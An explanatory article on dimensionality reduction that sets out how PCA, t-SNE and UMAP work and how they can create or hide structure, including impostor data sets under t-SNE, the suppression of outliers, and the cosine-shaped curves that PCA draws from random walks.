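# Projection artefacts in dimensionality reduction, and checking explanations with several independent methods

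## Turning high-dimensional data into a picture

Dimensionality reduction methods replace long lists of numbers with short ones, most familiarly to draw a scatterplot. Each item in a data set, which may have hundreds or thousands of measurements, becomes a single dot, and similar items should appear near each other. Biologists plot cells this way, geneticists plot people, and researchers who study neural networks plot the internal activity of language models. The plots often show clusters, curves or gaps. These patterns may be present in the original data, or they may be projection artefacts, which are patterns produced by the method or its settings that have no counterpart in the data. Researchers can seldom tell which from the plot alone, so they compare it with the results of other methods. The comparison is most useful when the other methods would not go wrong in the same way.

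A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that stands for one item. A scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector of 784 brightness values. For text, researchers usually run a passage through a language model and take a vector from the model's internal activity. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used such a model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers each. Each number is a coordinate, so each paragraph is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their coordinates, just as it is on paper.

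The resulting 373 million numbers are too many to read, but people can look at a plot of them. De Bodt and colleagues compare such plots to microscopes. Their own plots have revealed things they were not looking for, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and plots can also expose duplicate samples or wrong labels. They treat the patterns they see as hypotheses to be confirmed by a separate test, because a visual impression can mislead and is hard to shake off afterwards. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, two of the methods below (t-SNE and UMAP) gave clear clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics, while the oldest method, PCA, gave a fuzzy cloud. The sharper picture is not necessarily the more accurate one, and judging accuracy requires knowing how each method places its dots.

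### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) produces a flat shadow of the data. It begins by centring: it computes the average of all the vectors and subtracts it from each, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. It then finds the direction along which the points spread out most, in the sense that their positions along it have the greatest variance. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. In matrix terms, if x₁, …, xₙ are the centred vectors, the directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

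S = (1/n) (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ),

and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. A plot shows each point's position along the first two directions. The share of variance that the plot explains is λ₁ + λ₂ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. If the variances are 6, 3 and 1, a two-dimensional plot explains 90%.

Two components often explain much less of the variance in real data. In the plots by de Bodt and colleagues, they explained 6.6% for the Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8% for the genotypes of 3,450 people. The figure was 49.1% for 23,800 cells from the mouse cortex, but the researchers had already reduced each cell to 50 components before measuring the variance explained. A plot with a low share can still be useful. If the variance of the paragraphs were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, two components would explain about 0.26%, so 6.6% still reflects real structure.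 However, the plot doesn't show most of the differences between paragraphs.

Projecting data onto principal components can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Two points that differ only along a direction left out of the plot land on the same spot. This happened in the genotype plot, where one group of people overlapped with others on the first two components but was separate from them on the third. An advantage of PCA is that such errors are easy to look for by plotting more components.

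### t-SNE

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton set out t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which they designed for data that a linear projection represents poorly. The method aims to keep neighbouring points together and does not try to preserve all distances.

It first turns distances into probabilities. Around each point xᵢ it centres a Gaussian, or bell curve, of width σᵢ, and gives every other point xⱼ the weight

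w(i, j) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

Dividing j's weight by the total weight of all points other than i gives p(j|i), the probability of picking j as a neighbour of i. This probability is relatively high for close points and almost zero for distant ones.

The widths σᵢ depend on a setting called the perplexity. The perplexity of point i is 2 to the power H(i), where H(i) = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the point's choice of neighbour. It acts as an effective number of neighbours. For example, a point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The user picks one value, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives each point that value. This makes the bell curve narrow in dense regions and wide in sparse ones, so an isolated point gets as many effective neighbours as a point in a crowd, however far away those neighbours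 are.

Point i may favour j more than j favours i, so the method averages the two probabilities:

p(i, j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n,

where n is the number of points. The division makes all these values add up to 1.

The dots in the plot, y₁, …, yₙ, get probabilities of their own, from a different curve:

v(i, j) = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), and q(i, j) = v(i, j) divided by the sum of v over all ordered pairs of different points.

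This is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. It has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, which helps compensate for the lack of room in two dimensions. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. A plot that draws near neighbours at the right distance therefore doesn't have enough room for all the moderately distant points. An earlier version of the method used Gaussians for both the original data and the plot, and these points crowded together in the middle. Heavy tails let them move outwards. Before normalisation, a Gaussian similarity exp(−d²) falls to 0.01 at a distance d of about 2.1, while the t-distribution reaches the same value at about 9.9. The heavy tails are partly why t-SNE plots have empty space between groups.

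What remains is to move the dots until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as they can. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(i, j) log (p(i, j) / q(i, j)),

summed over all pairs. It is lopsided. Placing true neighbours far apart (large p, small q) costs a lot. Placing strangers close together costs little, and only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and any probability spent on the wrong pair is missing elsewhere. The algorithm starts from random positions near the centre and shifts the dots step by step. It pulls a pair together where p exceeds q and pushes it apart where q exceeds p. There are many resting places, so different starting positions can end in different pictures.

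The method can recover real groups. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted 6,000 handwritten digits, using all 60,000 images in the collection to work out which were neighbours. The plot clearly separated the ten digits, though the algorithm had no access to their labels. A classifier that gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour mislabelled 5.13% of images using the two plot coordinates and 5.75% using all 784 pixels. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that one cannot always infer from the plot how distinct a cluster is in the data.

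### UMAP

The theory behind uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) draws on topology and assumes that the data lie along a manifold, a curve or surface inside the larger space. The computation is simpler. The algorithm builds a graph and then lays it out, as McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) describe in *UMAP*.

It builds the graph by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours, where k is a setting. The link to the closest neighbour has full strength. The other links weaken with the extra distance beyond the closest neighbour, on a scale that the algorithm adjusts for each point. If two points are each among the other's k nearest neighbours, the algorithm combines their two links into one that is at least as strong as either, so two links of 0.5 become one of 0.75. If only one point has the other among its nearest neighbours, the link keeps its strength. As in t-SNE, points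 in crowded and empty regions end up with comparable ties to their surroundings.

In the layout, linked points attract each other in proportion to the strength of their link, and points also repel a random sample of the rest. These forces weaken as the process runs, until the points settle. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP's clusters usually look tighter than t-SNE's because its attraction is stronger. A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how closely points may pack together, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic. A UMAP cluster may therefore look compact because of the setting the user chose.

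In the same paper, McInnes and colleagues describe UMAP's weaknesses. The axes of a UMAP plot have no meaning of their own, unlike PCA's directions, and UMAP does not record how much each original measurement contributed to a point's position. When they gave the algorithm points scattered evenly at random through a cube, small values of k produced structure that came only from chance unevenness in the sample. They compare this to seeing constellations among the stars. The effect tends to fade as the sample grows, so it is mainly a concern for small, noisy data sets.

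### False neighbours, missing neighbours and two scores

Two basic errors cause most projection artefacts. False neighbours are points that are close together in the plot but not in the original space, while missing neighbours are close in the original space but not in the plot. Venna and Kaski (2007), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction as Information Retrieval*, treated a plot rather like a search engine and judged it by how well a reader can retrieve an item's true neighbours from it. A false neighbour is then a wrong result, and a missing neighbour is a correct result that the search missed. Many missing neighbours can split one group into two, and many false neighbours can merge two groups into one.

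Counting these errors misses some distortions. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat plane and placed the plane in three-dimensional space. PCA reproduced the plane perfectly, while t-SNE, at a perplexity of 30, drew patterns that are not in the data. Yet two standard quality measures, one based on distances and one on false neighbours, gave the two plots nearly the same scores. In the t-SNE plot, each dot had moved only a little relative to its neighbours, but the small shifts added up to gaps that look like structure. A good neighbourhood score is therefore weak evidence that a gap in the plot exists in the data.

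For clusters there is a more direct number, the silhouette score. It needs a list of which points belong to which cluster. For a point i, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and let b be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the whole data set is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1. Take the positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, with 0 and 1 in one cluster and 10 and 11 in the other. For the point at 0, a is 1 and b is 10.5, so s is about 0.90, and the average over the four points is also about 0.90. A score near 0 means that the clusters are hardly apart at all, and a negative one that points lie closer to another cluster than to their own. The formula works equally well on the original vectors and on the dots in a plot, and the two answers can be very different.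 Only a score from the original space bears on the data.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by direction and ignores their length. It is the sum of the products of their coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. It ignores length, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of exactly 1 although they are about 20 units apart. It also depends on the origin. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. A similarity measure therefore avoids the distortions of a plot, but its results still depend on choices that have to be justified, such as which measure to use and whether to centre the data.

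### Why some distortion is unavoidable

Better software cannot remove every artefact, as an example with four points shows. In three dimensions, four points can all lie at distance 1 from one another, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but this is impossible in a plane. Among any four points in a plane, some three form an angle of at least 90 degrees. This is because either the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, whose four angles add up to 360 degrees, or one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, and the three angles around it add up to 360 degrees. Both sides of that wide angle are at least as long as m, the smallest distance between any two of the four points, so by Pythagoras the side opposite is at least √2 · m, or about 1.41m. A square is the best possible arrangement, because its diagonals are exactly √2 times as long as its sides.

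Even the best drawing of the four points shows a faint cluster structure that the data don't have. If the points are split into two pairs, each point in the original space is at distance 1 from both its partner and the points in the other pair, so the silhouette score is 0. In the square, two pairs along opposite sides get a score of about 0.17. Higher dimensions allow more points to be equally far apart, and van der Maaten and Hinton note that ten dimensions can hold 11. Nearly equal distances are also common in real high-dimensional data, including the Wikipedia vectors.

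A picture that doesn't preserve exact distances may still be useful if it keeps neighbours close and other points apart. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) examined this weaker requirement in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They describe a data set by its neighbour graph, which links each pair of neighbours. They define a drawing as preserving the graph if, for some threshold r, every pair of neighbours lies less than r apart and every other pair lies at least α · r apart, where α is between 0 and 2. When α is 1 or more, a reader can recover the whole graph from the drawing. Smaller values allow some non-neighbours to lie closer together than some neighbours.

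The difficulty comes from hubs. Suppose one point has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other, and set α to 1. The six must all lie within r of the hub and more than r from one another. Any two of them then form an angle of more than 60 degrees at the hub. Six such angles would add up to more than 360 degrees, so a plane has room for at most five such neighbours.

The general theorem holds for any α between 0 and 2 and for n ≥ 82 points. For all but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of the possible graphs on n points, the space that holds the drawing must have dimension at least

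(log n − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α)).

Dimension here means doubling dimension, the smallest whole number d such that 2^d balls of half the radius can always cover a ball. The plane has doubling dimension 3. The required dimension grows with the logarithm of n, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for data sets of every size. The growth is slow, and with α equal to 1 the formula passes 3 only at about a million points. This result holds for every notion of distance in the drawing. For ordinary Euclidean space and α equal to 1, Snoeck and colleagues prove a much stronger lower bound of n/15 − 1/4 for all but a fraction 2^(−n) of graphs, which rules out a plane from 49 points on.

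Snoeck and colleagues conclude that two- and three-dimensional plots are bound to misrepresent part of the neighbourhood structure. Their theorem doesn't establish this for a particular data set, because it covers most graphs, not every graph. In a typical graph on n points, each point is linked to about half of the others, far more than the 15 or 30 neighbours used in a t-SNE or UMAP plot. For graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, the Euclidean bound no longer applies, and most need a dimension that grows slightly more slowly than log n. Even these graphs are mostly random in structure, whereas in real data the neighbours of a point are often neighbours of each other. Chains, rings and groups in which all points are neighbours fit into a few dimensions at any size. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how data along a smooth surface behave and what fraction of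 neighbourhoods two dimensions can keep. Given the theorem, a faithful plot can't be assumed to exist, so its existence needs to be checked for each data set.

### Three kinds of evidence

Such a check can use three kinds of evidence. Similarity measures, such as cosine similarity or a silhouette score on the original vectors, give a number without a plot, but a single number can hide which items or features produced it. Projections show the arrangement of all the items at once, with the distortions described above. Detailed explanations identify what a result depends on, and the two main kinds are attributions and interventions. An attribution assigns each input feature a share of the result. For cosine similarity this is simple arithmetic, because the score is a sum with one term per coordinate. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), for example, score 9/25, or 0.36, all of it from the first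 coordinate. An intervention deliberately changes the activity inside a network and records the effect on the output. If a plot shows the days of the week in a ring, for instance, a researcher can move the activity for one day to another place on the ring and see whether the model's answers change to match. An intervention tests whether the network uses the property a score measures, while an attribution can explain the score even if the network makes no use of that property. All three kinds of evidence usually start from the same vectors, so an unrepresentative choice of items can make all of them misleading.

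## Clusters that t-SNE exaggerates

A t-SNE plot can show two tight, widely separated groups when the original points are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues give an example with 100 points in 100 dimensions. The two groups have a silhouette score of 0.918 in the plot and 0.006 in the original data. The Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between groups by the largest distance within one, is 3.65 in the plot and 0.998 in the original data. A value below 1 means that some points in the same group are farther apart than some points in different groups. The discrepancy comes from how t-SNE turns distances into neighbour probabilities.

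### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Suppose that every squared distance in a data set grows by the same amount C. The weight that point i gives to point j becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

The first factor on the right is the same for every j, so it multiplies all of point i's weights equally. To get the probability p(j|i), t-SNE divides each weight by the sum of them all, and the factor cancels. Because this is true for any width σᵢ, the entropy at each width stays the same, and the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity ends at the same σᵢ. The algorithm uses the original data only through these probabilities, so it draws the same plot from the same starting positions. Multiplying every distance by a constant also leaves the plot unchanged, because σᵢ scales in proportion.

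One can easily build such data by giving each point an extra axis of its own, on which it sits at √(C/2) and every other point sits at 0. Points i and j then differ by √(C/2) on both i's axis and j's axis, so by Pythagoras their squared distance grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. With C = 100, each point moves about 7.07 along its own axis, and pairs at squared distances 1 and 9 end up at 101 and 109. Their distances rise from 1 and 3 to about 10.05 and 10.44, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.04. The t-SNE plot is the same before and after this change.

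### Impostor data sets

Adding a large constant to all distances makes them nearly equal, which drives the silhouette score towards 0. Bergam and colleagues use this to prove their Theorem 3. The theorem applies to any data set of n points with a well-defined silhouette score for some division into two or more clusters of at least two points each. For every ε above 0 and up to 1, there is another set of n points whose score for the same clusters is ε times the original score. At every perplexity between 1 and n − 1, t-SNE has exactly the same stationary plots for both data sets. Stationary plots are arrangements in which the forces on every dot balance, and they include every arrangement where the algorithm could settle. The proof shrinks the original distances while adding a growing constant, so the score moves continuously towards 0 and takes every value between the original score and 0.

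Corollary 4 applies this to a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1. For any even n ≥ 4, t-SNE can produce that same plot from data sets whose own scores range from 1 down to almost 0. The proof starts from two piles of n/2 identical points, a distance of 1 apart. t-SNE can match their probabilities exactly by drawing two dots at distance √(exp(1/2σ²) − 1), and adding a constant then spreads out the original points without moving the dots. The exact match requires a perplexity above n/2 − 1. At lower perplexities, each point gives the other pile no weight, so the two dots keep drifting apart and the plot looks no less clustered.

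Bergam and colleagues call the less clustered data set an impostor, and they built one from a standard single-cell data set of 2,638 cells, each with 50 coordinates after preprocessing. They computed the squared distances between all pairs of cells, rescaled them so that the largest was a small number ε, and added 1 to each. They then used classical multidimensional scaling, which recovers coordinates from a table of distances, to find points with these new squared distances. All the squared distances in the impostor lie between 1 and 1 + ε, yet its t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from that of the real cells.

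Bergam and colleagues report that PCA does not have this problem. One reason is that a reader could detect the impostor from the share of variance explained, which has no equivalent for a t-SNE plot. Adding a constant to the squared distances adds the same variance along each of the 2,637 directions that the impostor's points can span. As ε shrinks, the share of variance in the first two components therefore falls towards 2/2,637, or less than 0.1%.

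The impostor is unclustered by the silhouette score, because the gap between its clusters is tiny compared with the distances inside them. But adding a constant to the distances doesn't change their order. Every cell keeps the same nearest neighbours in the same order, so a classifier that relies on nearest neighbours would make the same predictions for both data sets. Theorem 3 therefore shows that a plot can exaggerate how distinct the groups are, but not that t-SNE creates groups that aren't in the data.

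Extreme impostors also need many dimensions. In 50 dimensions, at most 51 points can be equally far from one another, so the distances between 2,638 cells with 50 coordinates each cannot be arbitrarily close to equal. A researcher who ran t-SNE on 50 coordinates can rule out the most extreme impostors, though milder ones remain possible.

### Small differences and high-dimensional noise

The same invariance makes some data sets very unstable under t-SNE. Shrinking the distances and adding a constant can bring any data set arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, in which all distances are equal. Data sets very near a simplex can therefore produce every plot that t-SNE can produce. It follows (Theorem 5) that for any two possible plots of n points, however different, and any ε above 0, there are two data sets, one for each plot, whose corresponding squared distances have ratios between 1 −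 ε and 1 + ε. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points at distance 1 from one another. Changes within the theorem's limits for ε = 0.01 produced plots with strikingly different shapes. They designed these changes, so the demonstration doesn't show how often ordinary measurement error would do the same.

If all the points are equally far apart, there are no groups for the plot to show. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that for four or more such points, the best two-dimensional plot by t-SNE's own measure puts them all in the same place. When the distances are nearly equal, all the information is in the small differences between them. Magnifying those differences is useful if they reflect real groups, but an error if they are accidental.

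Real groups often do look like this in high dimensions. Lee and Verleysen described the invariance in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants* (2011), 15 years before the impostor theorem appeared at a conference, and considered it the reason for t-SNE's success. They begin with points drawn from a Gaussian in M dimensions. The standard deviation of the squared distances, divided by their mean, is √(2/M). That is 100% in two dimensions, 20% in 50 dimensions and about 3% in 2,000. A method that tries to reproduce the high-dimensional distances in a plane will fail, because distances in a plane vary much more. t-SNE can match the two because the part that all the squared distances share cancels out.

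To test this explanation, Lee and Verleysen disrupted the cancellation by including each point's zero distance to itself in the formula's sum of weights. They then measured what share of each point's nearest neighbours stayed nearby in the plot. The altered version did worse than ordinary t-SNE on 1,000 points from a 30-dimensional Gaussian and on 1,000 handwritten digits.

Bergam and colleagues accept that the invariance may be useful against noise. Independent noise with standard deviation s in each of D coordinates adds about 2Ds² to every squared distance, much as the private axes add C. This amount varies between pairs by a fraction of about √(2/D), so the cancellation is only approximate, but it improves as D grows. They sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became more alike, but the plot looked much the same.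 The two clusters were real in every case. Real groups can therefore have a silhouette score near 0 on the original vectors, so such a score cannot by itself prove that t-SNE created the clusters in a plot.

### One added point

The cancellation can fail when one point lies unusually close to all the others. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two well-separated Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the average of the 400, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but remained visible in the PCA plot.

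In high dimensions, a new point added at the average of the data can become the nearest neighbour of every other point. Bergam and colleagues call such a point a hub in their conference slides. If the squared distances between the original points are all about 1, the squared distance from each of them to the average is only about ½. Suppose that the squared distances are 0.99 within a cluster and 1.01 between clusters. Without the hub, t-SNE can in effect subtract 0.99 from both, which leaves a clear contrast between 0 and 0.02. With the hub at a squared distance of 0.495, it can subtract only 0.495, which leaves 0.495 and 0.515.

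The perplexity setting causes the rest of the distortion. At a perplexity of 30, a point can't assign nearly all its probability to the hub, so the algorithm widens the bell curve until other points get a share. For 400 points with exactly these distances, a point then assigns each member of its own cluster only about 1.3 times as much probability as each member of the other cluster. Without the hub, it would assign all its probability to its own cluster.

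Bergam and colleagues also prove an extreme version of this result, for a perplexity of 1. They compare a data set whose distances are all equal, with a silhouette score of 0 for every division into clusters, to one that has two clusters and a score of about 0.42. When a point is added at the average of each data set, t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs for both, because at this perplexity all of each original point's weight goes to the added point. Nobody would normally use a perplexity of 1, so the experiments are better evidence about practice.

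One of these experiments used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which the language model RoBERTa had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Bergam and colleagues added 220 points designed to link the topics, each a blend of one of two cluster centres and ten random articles. Adding these points could halve the articles' silhouette score in the plot, calculated with the true topics as the clusters. Both experiments are deliberate attacks, and a typical data set may contain no such points. But Lee and Verleysen had found a related problem that can arise by accident. When they added noisy near-duplicates to a set of digit images, t-SNE kept the duplicates together but preserved the wider neighbourhoods poorly. Each image had one neighbour that was much closer than the rest, which limited how much of the shared distance could cancel. A modified formula that ignored the difference between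 the first and second neighbour restored the quality.

### Outliers

t-SNE has the opposite effect on points that lie far from everything else, drawing them too close. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by its distance to the convex hull of the other points, the smallest convex region that contains them. They divide this distance by the diameter of the other points, or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1, and call the result α. α can be arbitrarily large in the original data. According to their Theorem 9, α in any stationary t-SNE plot is at most 3.266 plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. Another version of the paper gives a limit of 3. The limit applies to every data set and every perplexity.

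The proof uses the forces on the outlying dot. Each point's probabilities of picking a neighbour add up to 1, even if all its neighbours are very far away. After the averaging step, the outlier's p values therefore add up to at least 1/(2n), half the average for a point. The plot has a single scale for all dots, so a very distant dot's q values add up to almost 0. Its p total is then larger than its q total, and the algorithm pulls it inwards until the forces balance.

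The theorem still allows a dot three diameters away from all the others, which would be a conspicuous outlier. In the experiments, t-SNE suppressed outliers much more strongly than the theorem requires. Bergam and colleagues seldom saw an α above 0.2 in a t-SNE plot, and the outlier often landed among the other dots, where α is 0. PCA tended to preserve the α of the original data.

They also tried both methods on records of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of which were fraudulent. In a sample of 5,050 transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, each fraudulent point was an outlier relative to the legitimate ones. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions in with the others, while PCA kept most of them separate. But a PCA plot would not reveal a fraud that stood out only along directions outside the plot.

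The two kinds of added point had different effects on the plot of the BBC articles. Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 extreme outliers, five times the number of points that linked the topics. The silhouette score of the original articles in the plot rose slightly, but the outliers did not stand out clearly. A plot that separates known topics well can therefore contain hundreds of points unrelated to any of them.

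UMAP also suppressed distant outliers in the same kinds of test. It tended to place them deep inside clusters, which sometimes made the clusters themselves worse, whereas t-SNE more often left them at the edge. UMAP's exact response to an impostor differs from t-SNE's, because adding a constant to the squared distances can change the strength of UMAP's links. But the order of the distances stays the same, so UMAP still links each point to the same k neighbours.

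### What follows from a clustered plot

Researchers also have mathematical reasons to trust t-SNE, at least when the data have clear clusters. The main results concern early exaggeration, the standard practice of multiplying all the p values by a factor during the first steps, which strengthens attraction and draws groups together before the algorithm arranges the details. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that the dots of a well-defined cluster move towards each other exponentially fast during this phase. Their proof did not rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot.

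Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap for sets of n points that meet three conditions. Within each cluster, no squared distance is smaller than b/(1 + γ), where b is a typical value for that cluster and γ is a small number, and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within squared distance b. The squared distance between points in different clusters is at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of the two clusters' b values. No cluster has less than a tenth of the average size. With high probability, t-SNE with early exaggeration then gives a plot in which any two dots of one cluster are at most half as far from each other as they are from any dot outside it.

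These conditions allow clusters that are hard to see in the raw distances. Gaussian clusters in d dimensions have a radius of about √d, but their centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, up to constants and logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a separation of roughly 10 for clusters of radius 100. The average squared distance is then 20,000 within a cluster and 20,100 between clusters, which corresponds to a silhouette score of about 0.0025. So Arora and colleagues' guarantee and the impostor theorem apply to much the same kind of data. Arora and colleagues count the plot as a success because it separates the true groups, but it also makes the separation look large, which Bergam and colleagues count as an exaggeration.

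The guarantees don't fully match how t-SNE is normally used. Li and Mossel point out that the proofs let the exaggeration factor grow in proportion to the number of points, whereas in practice the usual factor is 12. This difference may not matter for data sets of up to roughly 20,000 points, where Linderman and Steinerberger show that their theorem covers the standard settings. The guarantee of Arora and colleagues describes the plot at the end of early exaggeration, but the algorithm normally continues for many more steps. In Li and Mossel's numerical examples, the dots moved substantially during those steps.

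Li and Mossel also studied points spread at random over a high-dimensional sphere, with a fixed width σ. They proved that the best plot by t-SNE's own measure squeezes nearly all the dots into a tiny region. Removing a thin band around the equator doesn't change this, even though it leaves two separate caps that the earlier guarantee suggests t-SNE should tell apart. Their examples mostly suggest that the two results are compatible, because the plot is very small but shows two groups when magnified. Within each group, however, many neighbouring dots were not neighbours in the data, so correct clusters do not guarantee a correct arrangement inside them.

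Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, presented real, well-clustered data sets that t-SNE failed to show as clustered, even after reasonable tuning. These data sets did not satisfy the conditions for Arora and colleagues' guarantees. These results and the added-point experiments mean that a plot without clusters is weak evidence that the data have none.

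Even where the guarantees apply, they establish only that the plot will show clusters if the data have clusters of the right kind. Inferring clusters in the data from clusters in the plot requires a further premise. Linderman and Steinerberger infer the number of clusters in the data from the number in the plot, but they assume from the start that the data are clustered. Without that assumption, a clustered plot justifies a hypothesis about which items belong together, because t-SNE has found neighbour probabilities that it can represent as groups. It doesn't justify any claim about how far apart the groups are, how tight they are or whether they contain outliers.

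Testing the hypothesis requires the original vectors and a separate test for each part of the claim. The silhouette score measures how strongly the groups are separated. A better test of whether the groups exist at all is to check whether an item's nearest neighbours predict its group, using labels that did not come from the plot.

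## Curves that PCA finds in random walks

PCA can produce a smooth curve from random data when the points form a sequence, even though it only flattens data and can't pull neighbouring points apart as t-SNE does. The standard example is a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. Researchers record comparable sequences when they save a neural network's parameters during training, measure brain activity during a movement or compare strains of a virus from year to year. They often run PCA on these sequences and connect the points in order.

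The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* uses PCA to plot several random walks. The path looks haphazard in 5 dimensions, but in 500 it runs steadily from left to right, dipping once along the way. The post's author had earlier seen similar shapes in the output of a sampling algorithm and concluded that the sampler was biased in some hidden direction. The author had also seen such curves in plots of a network's activity from layer to layer, where people took them for two behaviours, one that grows with depth and one that peaks and then fades.

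### From random steps to cosine waves

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out where the shape comes from. Take a walk of n steps in d dimensions, and let the positions be the rows of a matrix X and the steps the rows of a matrix R. Each step is the difference between two consecutive positions, so

SX = R,

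where S has 1s on the diagonal, −1s directly below it and 0s elsewhere. With three steps, the rows of SX are x₁, x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. Inverting S turns the differences back into running totals, X = S⁻¹R.

PCA needs the centred positions CX, where the matrix C subtracts the average. The usual next step is the covariance matrix, but the n × n table of dot products between positions has the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from a constant factor, and its eigenvectors give the shape of the path along each component. That table is

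(CX)(CX)ᵀ = C S⁻¹ (RRᵀ) S⁻ᵀ C.

The only random part is RRᵀ, the matrix of dot products between steps. When d is much larger than n, independent steps are almost perpendicular and almost equally long, so RRᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. That leaves C S⁻¹S⁻ᵀ C, which contains no random numbers, so every walk of n steps gives nearly the same plot, apart from mirror images.

*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (Moore and Ahmed, 2017) shows that the inverse of this matrix (strictly a pseudo-inverse, because centring removes one direction) is very simple. It has 2s on the diagonal, except for 1s in the top left and bottom right corners, and −1s on either side of the diagonal. Multiplying a sequence c₁, …, cₙ by it gives −cₜ₋₁ + 2cₜ − cₜ₊₁ at every point except the ends. If the sequence is a cosine wave, cₜ = cos(θ(t − ½)), the result is (2 − 2 cos θ)cₜ,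 which is the same wave multiplied by a constant. The wave is therefore an eigenvector if the same holds at the two ends, which requires the wave to be level there and so restricts θ to πk/n for whole numbers k. Along component k, the path follows a cosine that completes k half-cycles over the length of the walk.

A Lissajous curve is the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions each follow a cosine wave, so plotting any two components of a random walk against each other gives one. The first two components give a parabola, because cos 2φ = 2 cos² φ − 1. The first and third give an S-shaped curve, because cos 3φ = 4 cos³ φ − 3 cos φ. The second and third give a curve that crosses itself, forming a loop.

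### A large share of variance from chance alone

The eigenvalue for component k is 1 / (2 − 2 cos(πk/n)), which is close to n²/(π²k²) when k is small compared with n. Moore and Ahmed calculated the sum of all the eigenvalues as (n² − 1)/6. Dividing one by the other gives the share of variance for component k in a long walk:

6 / (π²k²).

For a random walk, the first component explains 60.8% of the variance, the second 15.2% and the third 6.8%. The first two together explain 76%, and the first 12 explain 95%. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, two components explained only 6.6%, although the paragraphs have topics and the walk has no preferred direction. When data form a sequence, a high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a plot shows meaningful structure.

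Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formula on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The path along each of the first five components generally differed from the predicted cosine by less than the width of the plotted line. Each component's share of the variance also matched the prediction, except for the very last components. The formula holds even when steps are more likely in some directions than others, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Moore and Ahmed found that even in walks with far fewer dimensions than steps, the first component's average share stayed close to 61%, though it varied more from walk to walk.

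A claim that a path is low-dimensional should be judged against what a random walk would give. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) adjusted a single input vector until a language model could reproduce a text from it, then lengthened the text one token at a time. The successive vectors form a path through a space of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, and 30 to 100 components explained 99% of its variance. A long random walk needs roughly 60 to 70 components to reach 99%. On one path of 1,000 tokens, two components explained 65.7%, less than they would for a random walk. Tarasov and colleagues limit their claim to the path. Equally good vectors, reached from the same start with different learning rates, lay far apart and nearly at right angles, so the set of solutions is not low-dimensional.

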